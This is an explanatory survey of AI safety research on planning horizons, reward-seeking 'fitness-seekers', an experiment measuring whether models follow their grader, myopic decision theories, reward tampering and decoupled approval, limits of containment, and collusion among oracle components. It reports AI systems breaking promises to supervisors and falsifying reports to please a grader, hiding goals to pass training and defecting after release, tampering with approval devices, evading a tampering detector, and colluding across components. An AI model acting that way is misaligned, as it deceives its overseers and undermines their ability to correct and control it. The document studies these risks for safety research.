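Researchers don't agree on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It looks for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line that influences the final word, and for earlier words that make the rhyme easier to reach. Altering a model's internal state could also change the rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) counts a model as planning only if one representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was coming. In rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

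*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. It studies rhyming couplets, in which a model given a first line ending in "fright" might end the second with "night". In three families of models, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the state at the line break.

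The disagreement is partly about what should count as planning. Still, the positive results show that training on one token at a time doesn't stop a model from looking ahead.

Looking ahead to a rhyme, however, is very different from caring about what happens after the poem. Training scores the model on text that includes the rhyme, so preparing for it is ordinary competence within an episode. A model that cared about what happens after the episode might write a worse couplet now to get easier poems later. None of the rhyming experiments gave a model the chance to make that trade.

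### Fitness-seekers

A model might also learn to care about its own success in training. This is a simple goal that works in every training task, but "success" can cover different stretches of time. Safety researchers writing in 2026 use the term fitness-seekers for systems that aim at whatever causes training or selection to keep them. Their account distinguishes between several kinds:

- A return-on-the-action seeker wants its current action to earn as much as possible of the reward that will reinforce that action.
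- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants as much reward as possible over the whole episode.
- A deployment influence-seeker wants developers to choose it for real work, even if it has to give up reward for this.

Suppose a component drafts a contract and then answers questions about it, and the developers reinforce each action only with its own reward. A vague draft earns 0.9 and leads to answers that earn 0.2, while a precise draft earns 0.7 and leads to answers that earn 0.8. A system that cares only about the reward for its current action writes the vague draft. A system that cares about the total reward writes the precise one, because it earns 1.5 instead of 1.1. A system that wants to be deployed writes whichever draft it expects the developers to value when they decide what to release.

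Developers of language models often give a single reward at the end of the task. Every action then shares the same reward, so a system that cares only about the reward for its current action and one that cares about the reward for the whole episode behave identically in training. The difference matters for safety because taking control of anything important with a single action would be close to impossible, but an episode may provide enough actions to do it, particularly if the system regards its entire deployment as one long episode.

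The account also proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own reward inside an isolated computer. A system that wants reward on this action or episode should set the reward to its maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it. A deployment influence-seeker should decline the offer, which would make it look well behaved. The test requires the model to believe the developers, because a model that suspects a trap may decline for that reason.

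Developers who find a reward-seeker and train away the visible misbehaviour may therefore end up with a model that has stopped caring about reward, or with one that cares about remaining in use and has learned to hide it. A short horizon also may not last. Once a deployed system has little left to gain in the near term, a slight interest in later influence could start to determine its behaviour.

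Fitness-seekers may be more likely than schemers, since a schemer has to reason from a distant goal back to the need for reward. That extra reasoning is never necessary for doing well in training, so training might remove it. But this argument is theoretical, and real models would probably have mixed motives.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research tested part of this picture on real models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something else.

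Telling the model in a prompt what its grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer doesn't work well, because the model may recognise a test and act accordingly. The researchers instead trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, while another copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI system acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't imitate one.

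The documents had to describe both parties' opposing preferences so that a model would have to side with one of them. In early trials the researchers described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that changed its style in those trials might have been trying to please its users.

The measure compares how often each copy shows the behaviour:

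gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here p₁ is the rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it, and p₂ is the rate when the grader favours its opposite. A positive gap means the model shows the behaviour more often when the grader favours it. The logarithm keeps the measure sensitive to changes when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to favour the grader, one to favour the leadership, and one to favour users. The method correctly identified the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of tasks. It was less successful with the user version, which sided slightly with the grader on three of the four. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

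They then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the model's preference for one party over the other changed comparatively little.

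In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In terms of the formula, the gap rose from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A similar pattern appeared when a model could falsify a report.

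The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training by Redwood Research. In tests of one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

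This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce goals nobody intended. It doesn't show how far ahead those goals extend, because a model that wants approval only for the current task would give the same results as one that wants approval to protect a plan for next year. The first model would have the short-horizon goal that some designers hope for, even though it breaks promises to get approval. Apollo's researchers think current models mostly want approval for its own sake, but their method can't confirm this.

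The evidence of a rise during training also comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. When a model shows no effect, the researchers can't easily tell whether it is not a reward-seeker or failed to apply what the documents taught it. Implanted beliefs can also have unintended effects. The team once taught Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase its abilities if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that they had already erased them, and did badly because it thought it could do no better.

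The team's open problems include finding better ways to change beliefs, checking that the documents change nothing else, and learning whether more capable models can recognise implanted facts. They would also like test models with known degrees of reward-seeking, because they can use each existing one only to check whether the method gave the right answer.

### What would settle the matter

A direct test would let a model give up reward now for a gain in a later episode, as the button and the prisoner's dilemma do. If a model that wants reward and believes the offer gives up c points in this episode to gain b points in the next, it gives the next episode a weight of at least c/b. For example, if it will give up 1 point to gain 4 but not to gain 3, the weight is between 1/4 and 1/3. The experimenters would have to keep these trades out of training, or they would only learn whether the model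 had been taught to refuse them.

A model with a distant goal could still refuse in order to look short-sighted. Apollo's method suggests a way around this. One copy of the model could learn from documents that a certain choice increases its reward in later episodes, while another copy learns that the same choice decreases it. The reward in the current episode would be the same for both. If the model gives later episodes no weight, both copies should choose the same way. Apollo's researchers propose testing whether a model seeks approval as a means to something else by changing its beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term goals. If the model stops trying to please graders once it believes they have no such power, it probably wanted their approval for some other purpose.

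Researchers could also try to determine a model's horizon by examining its internals. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* doubts that rewarding short-sighted behaviour will ever be enough and expects developers to need training methods that act directly on the model's internal mechanisms. Ma and Rui's distinction applies here, because a component that reasons well about next year will contain information about next year whether or not its goals extend that far. Finding that information would not reveal the component's goals. To test those, researchers would have to replace the model's internal estimate of a later reward with a different one and see whether its present action changes.

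They would first need to try this on models whose horizons they already knew, as Apollo's team did with models trained to please a particular party. Even that may be difficult, because Xu and Hubinger concede that nobody has a precise account of short-horizon cognition.

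## How an agent that cares only about now can still act for later

Even if an agent's goal really does end with the current episode, it may still behave as if later episodes mattered to it, because of what it believes about other agents or its own situation. It may therefore pass up an immediate gain that would have bad consequences later.

### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia* uses the example of a button that gives an agent 1 reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses it, because an agent that leaves it alone is giving up reward now for more later, which is the same kind of trade a deceptive agent makes.

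Here the agent in each episode wants only that episode's reward, which depends on its own choice and on the choice of the agent before it:

| | This agent presses | This agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Previous agent pressed | 1 − 10 = −9 | −10 |
| Previous agent refrained | 1 | 0 |

Pressing the button earns an agent 1 more in either row. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, because only the first has no predecessor. If none press, each gets 0. These later agents would each gain 9 from an agreement not to press, but they can't negotiate one because each agent acts after its predecessor has finished.

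An agent might get the benefit of such an agreement without negotiating. It may reason that the agents in other episodes think as it does and face the same problem, so they will choose whatever it chooses. If it presses the button, its predecessor almost certainly pressed it too, and it gets −9. If it refrains, its predecessor almost certainly refrained too, and it gets 0. This reasoning, known as superrationality, leads the agent to leave the button alone. It does so only for its own benefit and still gives no weight to its successor's reward.

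The agents need not be exact copies. If p is the probability that the previous agent made the same choice, pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10p and refraining has one of −10(1 − p). With p = 0.6, these are −5 and −4, so the agent refrains. It refrains whenever p is above 0.55, so the two choices need to match only slightly more than half the time.

This reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about something that has already happened. An agent that considers only what its action causes would press, because it cannot change what its predecessor did. Whether a short-horizon goal leads to short-horizon behaviour therefore depends partly on the agent's decision theory, its rule for turning goals and beliefs into choices.

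In a real case of deception, the agents might be trading something other than points. Xu and Hubinger suggest continued existence, since training could greatly change a model that reveals an unwanted goal. Another possibility is deployment, which is unlikely for any particular version of a model but could be extremely valuable to it. A one-in-a-million chance of something worth 10 million points has an expected value of 10 points, ten times the button's reward.

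### Not knowing which episode it is in

An agent that reasons only about what its actions cause may also refrain if it doesn't know where it is in time. Suppose a press takes 10 from every agent after episode 1,000, instead of from the next agent. An agent that knows it is in episode 5 presses. If it can't tell, and thinks it is in a late episode with probability p, pressing has an expected value of

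1 − 10p.

This is 0.5 when p is 0.05 and −1 when p is 0.2. Above one tenth, the agent leaves the button alone.

The calculation assumes that an agent in a late episode also loses 10 from its own press. If only presses in early episodes did harm, a late agent would lose nothing from its own press. It would then also need the superrational argument, in which its choice is taken to settle what the early agents did.

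Xu and Hubinger illustrate the effect of uncertainty with a game between Alice and Bob, who each care only about their own reward in a single round. There is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that each player's choice counts as the other's. The table gives Alice's reward first.

| Choices | Without swapping | Average with a 50% chance of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
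| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Without swapping, Alice does better by defecting if Bob cooperates, and gets −1 either way if he defects. (Changing the reward for mutual defection to −0.5 each would make this a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which she does better by defecting in both cases, without affecting the argument.) With swapping, she does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. She gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

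A smaller chance of swapping would also be enough. If the chance is s, Alice earns 2 − 3s on average by defecting against a cooperator. When s is greater than one third, this is less than the 1 she earns by cooperating. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what position in society they will have.

An AI system may be similarly unsure whether it is in training or deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions a more speculative possibility, which it attributes to Carlsmith. A short-horizon system might suspect it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has taken over the world and wants to reward systems that help bring the takeover about. Suppose helping would earn the system 500 points in the simulation and lose it 1 point in ordinary training. If the system thinks there is a 1%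 chance that it is in the simulation, it expects to gain 5 points and lose 0.99, so it helps. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because both the gain and the loss fall within the current episode.

Incentives from outside need not involve a simulation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that many systems of this kind take little to satisfy, so other AI systems or people seeking power could easily influence them. These outsiders might not even need to break into the developer's systems to offer incentives.

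### Deferring in order to exist

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment about a stranger who tosses a coin. It lands tails, and he asks you for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

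Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. STOP gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the agent in the previous episode 10. An agent that takes its own existence for granted presses STOP.

But the previous agent may be simulating this one to decide whether to let it exist. The previous agent gains 10 if its successor presses DEFERENCE and nothing if it presses STOP. An agent that thinks it may be in this simulation has a reason to defer, since pressing STOP there could prevent it from ever existing. Existing can be worthwhile because, in a long chain where every agent defers, each loses 1 by deferring and gains 10 when its successor defers.

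The previous agent may not need a simulation if it can work out what its successor would do. Xu and Hubinger imagine a deployed model that reasons about whether it would exist if it were not disposed to defer to its past versions. It might then continue to serve those versions' values, especially where doing so interferes little with its own goals. The old values could therefore still influence the model's behavior after developers had corrected them.

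### A deliberately limited decision theory

One possible repair is to build agents that don't reason in these ways. Xu and Hubinger call the rule they would need "dumb decision theory". An agent that follows it must meet five requirements:

1. It always defects against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, described below.
2. It tries to cheat on any deal that rests only on agents predicting each other, and cannot commit itself in advance.
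3. It never reasons about which of several agents or episodes it might be, because it always thinks it knows.
4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging.
5. It never turns itself into an agent that breaks these rules, and never builds one.

Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, meets the first, second and fourth requirements. An agent that follows it presses the button because the previous agent has already acted, and keeps the $100 because the coin has already landed. Xu and Hubinger think it might meet the third requirement, but it fails the fifth.

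Newcomb's problem shows why an agent that follows causal decision theory can have reason to change how it will choose later. A predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take the closed box alone. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. But if the agent learns beforehand that the predictor is about to inspect its code, it will rewrite itself to take only the closed box, because the rewrite would cause the predictor to put in the million. The agent then gets $1 million instead of $1,000.

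An agent that cares only about the current episode can still gain by rewriting itself to act for later. The danger arises when someone will examine the agent and then reward it according to what they expect it to do, and both happen within that episode. In the button problem, by contrast, a causal agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, because its predecessor has already acted.

The third requirement is also harder to meet than it seems. A commenter pointed out that an agent could be certain who it is and also certain that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give it a very specific belief, roughly that humans created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone can control an AI system's beliefs that precisely.

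Xu and Hubinger had hoped BoMAI's planning might help, because BoMAI plans using only the world-model it considers most likely. The commenter replied that this works only while the agent thinks it probably isn't in a simulation. Suppose it has two world-models, an ordinary one and one that places it in a simulation. If it gives the simulation model a probability of 40%, it ignores that model completely, but at 60% it plans as though it were certainly in a simulation.

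The same commenter disliked the idea of relying on systems that remain dumb in some ways while becoming far more capable than people in others. The reply was that such an agent need not be dumb in any deep sense, and might regard agents that accept these deals as giving up reward for nothing. But a capable system could also notice that agents that accept them would do better in the problems they actually face, a point conceded in the reply.

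### An agent that thinks it cannot influence other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* instead describes an agent whose causal model labels some parts as the decisions of agents. LCDT stands for "Lonely CDT", where CDT is causal decision theory. When choosing an action, the agent cuts every causal path from that action at the point where the path reaches another agent's decision or one of its own future decisions. It then predicts those decisions from a fixed prior expectation of what it will do, so its predictions stay the same whichever action it considers. The cuts apply only while it chooses, so at other times it can learn accurately how its actions affect people.

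For example, suppose an agent acts once in training and once in deployment, but can't tell which it is in and doesn't remember having acted before. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the developers stop it. If it cooperates, it gets nothing and goes on to deployment, where defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. An agent that defects with probability d each time can expect

d + (1 − d) × 4d = 5d − 4d².

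This is highest when d is 5/8, so an agent following the best plan would pass the training test three times out of eight and could then defect after release. The post gives d as one third, which doesn't fit these rewards.

An LCDT agent always defects. It assumes that its action cannot influence the overseer in training, so it sees no benefit in cooperating there, and defecting in deployment clearly benefits it. The proposal's supporters want this result because developers would discover the bad goal in training and could correct it. In the discussion, Hubinger described the aim as an agent that defects in deployment only if it also defects in training.

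The same assumption makes the agent much less useful. It can't ask a person to open a door, because it expects the person to do the same thing whether or not it asks. If its reward depends on a human reading its answer and approving, it is indifferent between all answers, so it would be a poor fit for an approval-directed design with a live human overseer. The proposal instead uses it to imitate a system such as HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person consults copies of themselves. The agent can then improve its score by matching the answer it expects from HCH, without influencing anyone.

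A reader objected that the cuts leave the agent with an incoherent picture of the world. If it considers burning a kite that someone is flying, it predicts that the kite will be gone, but also that the person will be as likely as before to steer it left or right. Hubinger accepted this, since the agent could still imitate HCH and the incoherence appears only when it makes decisions. The reader also worried that the agent would do great harm to people for a tiny gain if the harm ran through paths it ignores. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to prevent deception, not to produce good goals, so developers would see this behaviour in training and could correct it.

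LCDT also depends on labelling agents correctly. If the agent models a person as a collection of cells, none of which is an agent, it cuts no causal links and can plan to manipulate them. Even with correct labels, the agent may believe that it can't affect which of two buttons a person presses, and still swap the wires behind the buttons. One of the proposal's defenders replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could notice it.

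The simulation problem can also return. Another commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and rewards them for a particular action. A simple program could check the action and give the reward. That program wouldn't count as an agent, so LCDT would leave the link to it intact. If the LCDT agent thinks it may well be one of the copies, it has an immediate reason to do what the hostile agent wants.

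If an LCDT agent imitates HCH accurately, its simulation might itself contain agents, and the LCDT agent would then ignore part of the effect of its own adjustments to the simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern. He hoped the system could simulate an agent without creating one, but acknowledged that this might be impossible to do efficiently.

LCDT handles self-modification better than ordinary causal decision theory. The agent assumes that it can't influence its own future decisions, so it expects no benefit from rewriting itself. But it also sees no reason to stay as it is. A reader suggested that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would assume that its future self would give the same answers anyway.

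LCDT does not rule out long-term plans. An LCDT agent might start building a paperclip factory if it already expects its future self to continue the work and no other agent is on the causal path from its action to the result.

### A planner whose model stops early

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, limits the horizon without relying on labels for agents. His agent learns how its environment behaves and uses this knowledge to build a separate planning model that covers only the next N steps, although the real agent will keep acting indefinitely. The agent finds the plan that earns the most reward in the model, takes the first action in the real world, and plans again from the new situation. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the agent deliberately plans for a world that differs from the real one.

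Suppose a factory can give up 50 paperclips' worth of production to install a machine that makes two extra paperclips a day. A planner that looks 30 days ahead installs the machine because it expects 60 extra paperclips, but one that looks only 20 days ahead expects 40 and doesn't. The 20-day planner also never starts a project whose benefits all arrive after day 20.

Holtman expects this to make oversight easier, because people have fewer long-term schemes to look for behind the agent's actions. Mistakes in how the reward function values the distant future also have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its inability to plan further ahead.

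His planners also build the planning model without using anything the system has learned about its own behaviour. This seems to leave little room for superrational reasoning, although the environment model might still include other systems that behave like the planner.

The main difficulty is choosing the limit N. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* objects that nobody knows how to estimate a suitable value, since too small a limit makes the system useless and too large a limit allows deception. The limit also moves forward each time the agent plans. If every upgrade to the factory pays for itself within 20 days, a long series of upgrades could give the agent far more power than anyone intended, even though no plan looks more than 20 days ahead.

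A capable planner might also tamper with itself. Holtman imagines an agent whose reward is the number that a paperclip counter sends to its computer. If the agent understands the computer well enough, it may find that changing the stored number earns more reward than making paperclips. Even a 1% chance of entering an enormous number would have a higher expected reward. The agent might damage its own safeguards while tampering, and could do so within N steps.

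Holtman's remedies include capping the reward and adding alarms around the computer. Let B be the most the agent could ever gain by tampering once the cap is in place, and let the penalty for setting off an alarm be 200B. If the agent thinks it has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm, it still expects to lose

0.01 × 200B = 2B,

which is more than it could gain. The calculation depends on the agent predicting the alarms reasonably well, and Holtman accepts that some risk would remain.

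These measures don't stop the agent from building another AI system to help it. It would build one to earn more reward within its planning model, so it would have no reason to copy its own safety mechanisms into the helper. It would also have no reason to give the helper a short horizon, since nothing the helper does after step N affects the plan. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such helpers in an emergency is unsolved.

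### What ordinary training favours

Developers might not need to specify a decision theory if training already favours agents that refuse these deals. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects reward-seeking agents to refuse them if trained by policy gradients, which reinforce what works within an episode, but not if selected by an outer loop.

Pressing the button adds 1 to the reward of every episode, whether the agent begins at 0 or at −10. Policy-gradient training therefore keeps making pressing more likely, even though this makes the agents worse off overall. If they press with probability p, their average reward is p − 10p = −9p, which falls from −4.5 to −9 as p rises from 0.5 to 1. Training likewise discourages paying the coin-tossing stranger, because an agent that pays loses $100 in that episode.

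The commenter's argument requires training to include tasks in which one episode harms the next. Few developers deliberately build such tasks, and an agent that has never met one may reason about it in any of the ways described above. Training may also do little to stop an agent from acting as if it were in a simulation. The commenter expects that a simulator would usually reward the same actions as training, so training would have nothing to penalise.

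Redwood Research considers a related argument about agents that want reward only for their current action. Such an agent would have to cooperate across several actions to seize control of the reward system, but once it had control, it would have no reason to reward the earlier actions. This resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he expects payment in town, but the traveller has no reason to pay after arriving. In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that don't repay past help, so at the earlier steps the agent should expect no reward for helping and refuse.

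Redwood Research is not very reassured by this. An action that controlled the reward system could reward all the others while giving up almost nothing, so a slight concern for them, or a habit of honouring beneficial deals that are easy to keep, might be enough to make it do so. Each action would still have an incentive to leave the risk of getting caught to the others, but Redwood Research considers cooperation quite plausible anyway.

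A short-horizon goal may also fail to survive long reflection. An agent that wants only its current reward has little reason to make sure it wants the same thing tomorrow. If it also has a weak long-term goal, that goal gives it a reason to shape what it will want later. Redwood Research therefore thinks the long-term goal is somewhat likely to become dominant as the agent reflects, even if that goal had almost no influence on behaviour during training.

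## Whether containment holds, for one component and for many

Developers who can't be sure of a component's goals can still limit what it can reach. But a useful component always has some channel to the outside world, because somebody reads its output and decides its reward. A short horizon doesn't protect that channel if interfering with it immediately increases the component's reward.

### Tampering that pays at once

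*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy instead of becoming more useful. With a discount factor of 0, it has no incentive to create future opportunities to do this, but it will still take any single action that raises the next rating.

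Suppose an avatar in a simulated world can either collect an apple or kick the device that records its overseer's approval. The overseer would give 5 for collecting and 1 for kicking, but a kick adds 10 to the next number the device records. Kicking therefore earns 11, so training teaches the avatar to kick.

The avatar could instead describe each action and wait for a rating before acting, so that no action could affect its own rating. This would require an overseer at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, called the query action. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose the query action.

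Suppose the avatar currently chooses each action half the time. A kick still adds 10, but to the rating of whichever action the query is about. The average recorded rating is ½ × 5 + ½ × 15 = 10 for queries about collecting and ½ × 1 + ½ × 11 = 6 for queries about kicking. Collecting is still 4 points ahead, as in the overseer's honest ratings, so training favours it.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever the device records d + c, where d is the true approval for the query and c is a shift that doesn't depend on the query. Let g be the change to the agent that would make the query action more likely. Because the agent draws its action and its query independently, the average effect of the shift on training is

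E[c] × E[g] = 0.

E[g] is 0 because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the changes cancel out on average.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only its own rating, for example by persuading the overseer that actions of that kind are good. If a kick added 10 only to queries about kicking, and the avatar kicked with probability p, the average rating recorded for kicking would be 1 + 10p. Training would still favour collecting if p were below 0.4, but would favour kicking if p were higher. Uesato and colleagues therefore suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if the agent rarely tries them.

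They tested it in a 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so the avatar can change its feedback by pushing or carrying a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, using recorded reward | 78% | 1.0 |
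| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Short-sighted approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Short-sighted approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, using true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents tamper by accident. The short horizon accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training. Agents trained on approval without decoupling didn't go looking for the blocks, but they tampered with them when they came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most or all of the remaining tampering above the accidental rate.

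The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### How much the overseer should see

In these experiments, the approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, not from a human overseer, and nothing the avatar did could change the network's judgement. But a person has to learn something about an action to judge it, and that information may influence the person. *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that perfect decoupling is impossible and that decoupling in practice means presenting the same information in a less coercive form.

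The post illustrates the trade-off with Ngo's example of a propaganda book. An overseer who sees only an outline is safer from persuasion than one who reads the manuscript, but less able to predict what the book will do to its readers. If overseers reject whatever they can't judge, the agent can take only actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain, which makes it less competitive.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder because many queries concern actions the agent never takes, so the overseer has to imagine what would have followed. Uesato and colleagues expect people to find it easier to rate broad actions, such as sending a robot to a place, than individual motor commands. But a broad action can contain a series of smaller ones, so the agent may be able to tamper within a single step. MONA's designers face the same problem when they choose the length of a step.

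### Why no test can clear every program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no general procedure can check every program for these problems before developers run it. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always tell whether running a program on a given input would harm people.

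1. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, then does something harmful.
2. The new program reaches its harmful part only if T stops.
3. Harm therefore answers "yes" for the new program exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm could then decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program and take at least one harmful action. They call a system containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act.

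This second requirement makes the result less worrying than the paper's title suggests. A checker that refuses every program is perfectly safe. A more useful one could approve only programs it can prove harmless and refuse the rest, including some harmless ones. The theorem rules out a checker that makes no mistakes in either direction, but developers don't need one, because they choose which programs to write and run. For example, they can give a component a fixed time limit, which makes it easy to tell whether it will stop.

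Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers already prove useful properties of restricted programs, such as train schedulers. But Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a system that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and a general programming language, and would take the state of the world as its input. In their view, the restrictions that make proofs possible would make the system useless for such problems.

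A divided architecture might avoid this dilemma, since no component has to handle the whole problem, but simple parts can form a system as hard to predict as any program. Turing's model of a computer is a small fixed controller that reads and writes on an unlimited tape. A simple component that can keep adding to a shared file and reading it back has much the same structure. We could then prove something about the component alone and still know little about what the architecture can do.

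In practice, developers will first meet a more ordinary obstacle, which is that they lack a precise definition of harm and an accurate model of how people will respond to a component's answers. They would need both to prove that a component is harmless, even one whose running time is strictly limited.

### Two harmless halves

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a case where combining components creates the danger. Operators believe that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that the operators consider safe, but together the oracles can produce any of 1,024 messages, and nobody has established that all of those are safe.

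If the operators can't score the first half until they have the second, neither oracle has received its reward when people read the complete message. Suppose each oracle gets a reward of 0.9 for an honest answer and 1 for release. If the first oracle sends half of a dangerous message and the second doesn't complete it, the first gets nothing. It gains by trying only if it estimates that the second is more than 90% likely to complete the message. A short horizon doesn't remove this incentive, because release would bring the reward within the current episode.

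The problem disappears if the operators can run the first oracle, check its half, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. The first oracle then can't gain from anything the second does.

Whether one oracle's answer can be checked before the next is consulted depends on the question. Suppose a water company is looking for a leak in one of 1,024 sections of pipe, divided into 32 districts of 32 sections. The first oracle can name the district, and the company can check that answer with a pressure test before asking the second oracle for the section. If the company instead wants the 10-bit combination of a safe, and each oracle gives half, it cannot check either half separately because the lock reveals nothing until someone enters all 10 bits.

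The counterfactual oracle has a similar weakness, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after the first oracle's answer has been erased. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased, and let F be the quantity they forecast. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either forecast. But the first oracle's reward leads it to report E(F | E₁), which includes cases where people read the second forecast.

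The company that would earn 6 without any published forecast shows the difference. Suppose the second oracle predicts 6 and has a 1 in 100 chance of erasure. If people read its forecast, the company earns 7.8, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. A first oracle that foresees all this reports

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782

instead of 6.

### When components might collude

Settling every reward before the next component starts would be slow, and it is impossible when components have to check one another's work. Drexler therefore looks for conditions that make collusion unlikely even among untrusted components. He listed these conditions in his 2019 report, except the one about communication, which he added in a 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

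| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few components | Many components |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | It fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposing objectives |
| Any two components can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others mostly can't observe |
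| All of them know these circumstances | They lack shared knowledge of the circumstances |

Drexler argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway, because competing proposals, varied critics and restricted information also make the answers more reliable.

The conditions reinforce one another. Suppose ten critics examine a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 50% chance of going along with it. If a single objection is enough to stop the plan, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through. If it needs only six of the ten votes, the chance rises to about 38%. Adding critics therefore helps most when a single objection can stop a plan, which requires people who can tell a sound objection from a false alarm.

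Those figures also assume that the critics decide independently. If all ten are copies of one model, the plan may get past them about half the time. The copies may not need to communicate, since superrational reasoning would let each predict the others from its own choice. In the two-oracle case, a copy might easily be more than 90% sure that its partner will complete the message.

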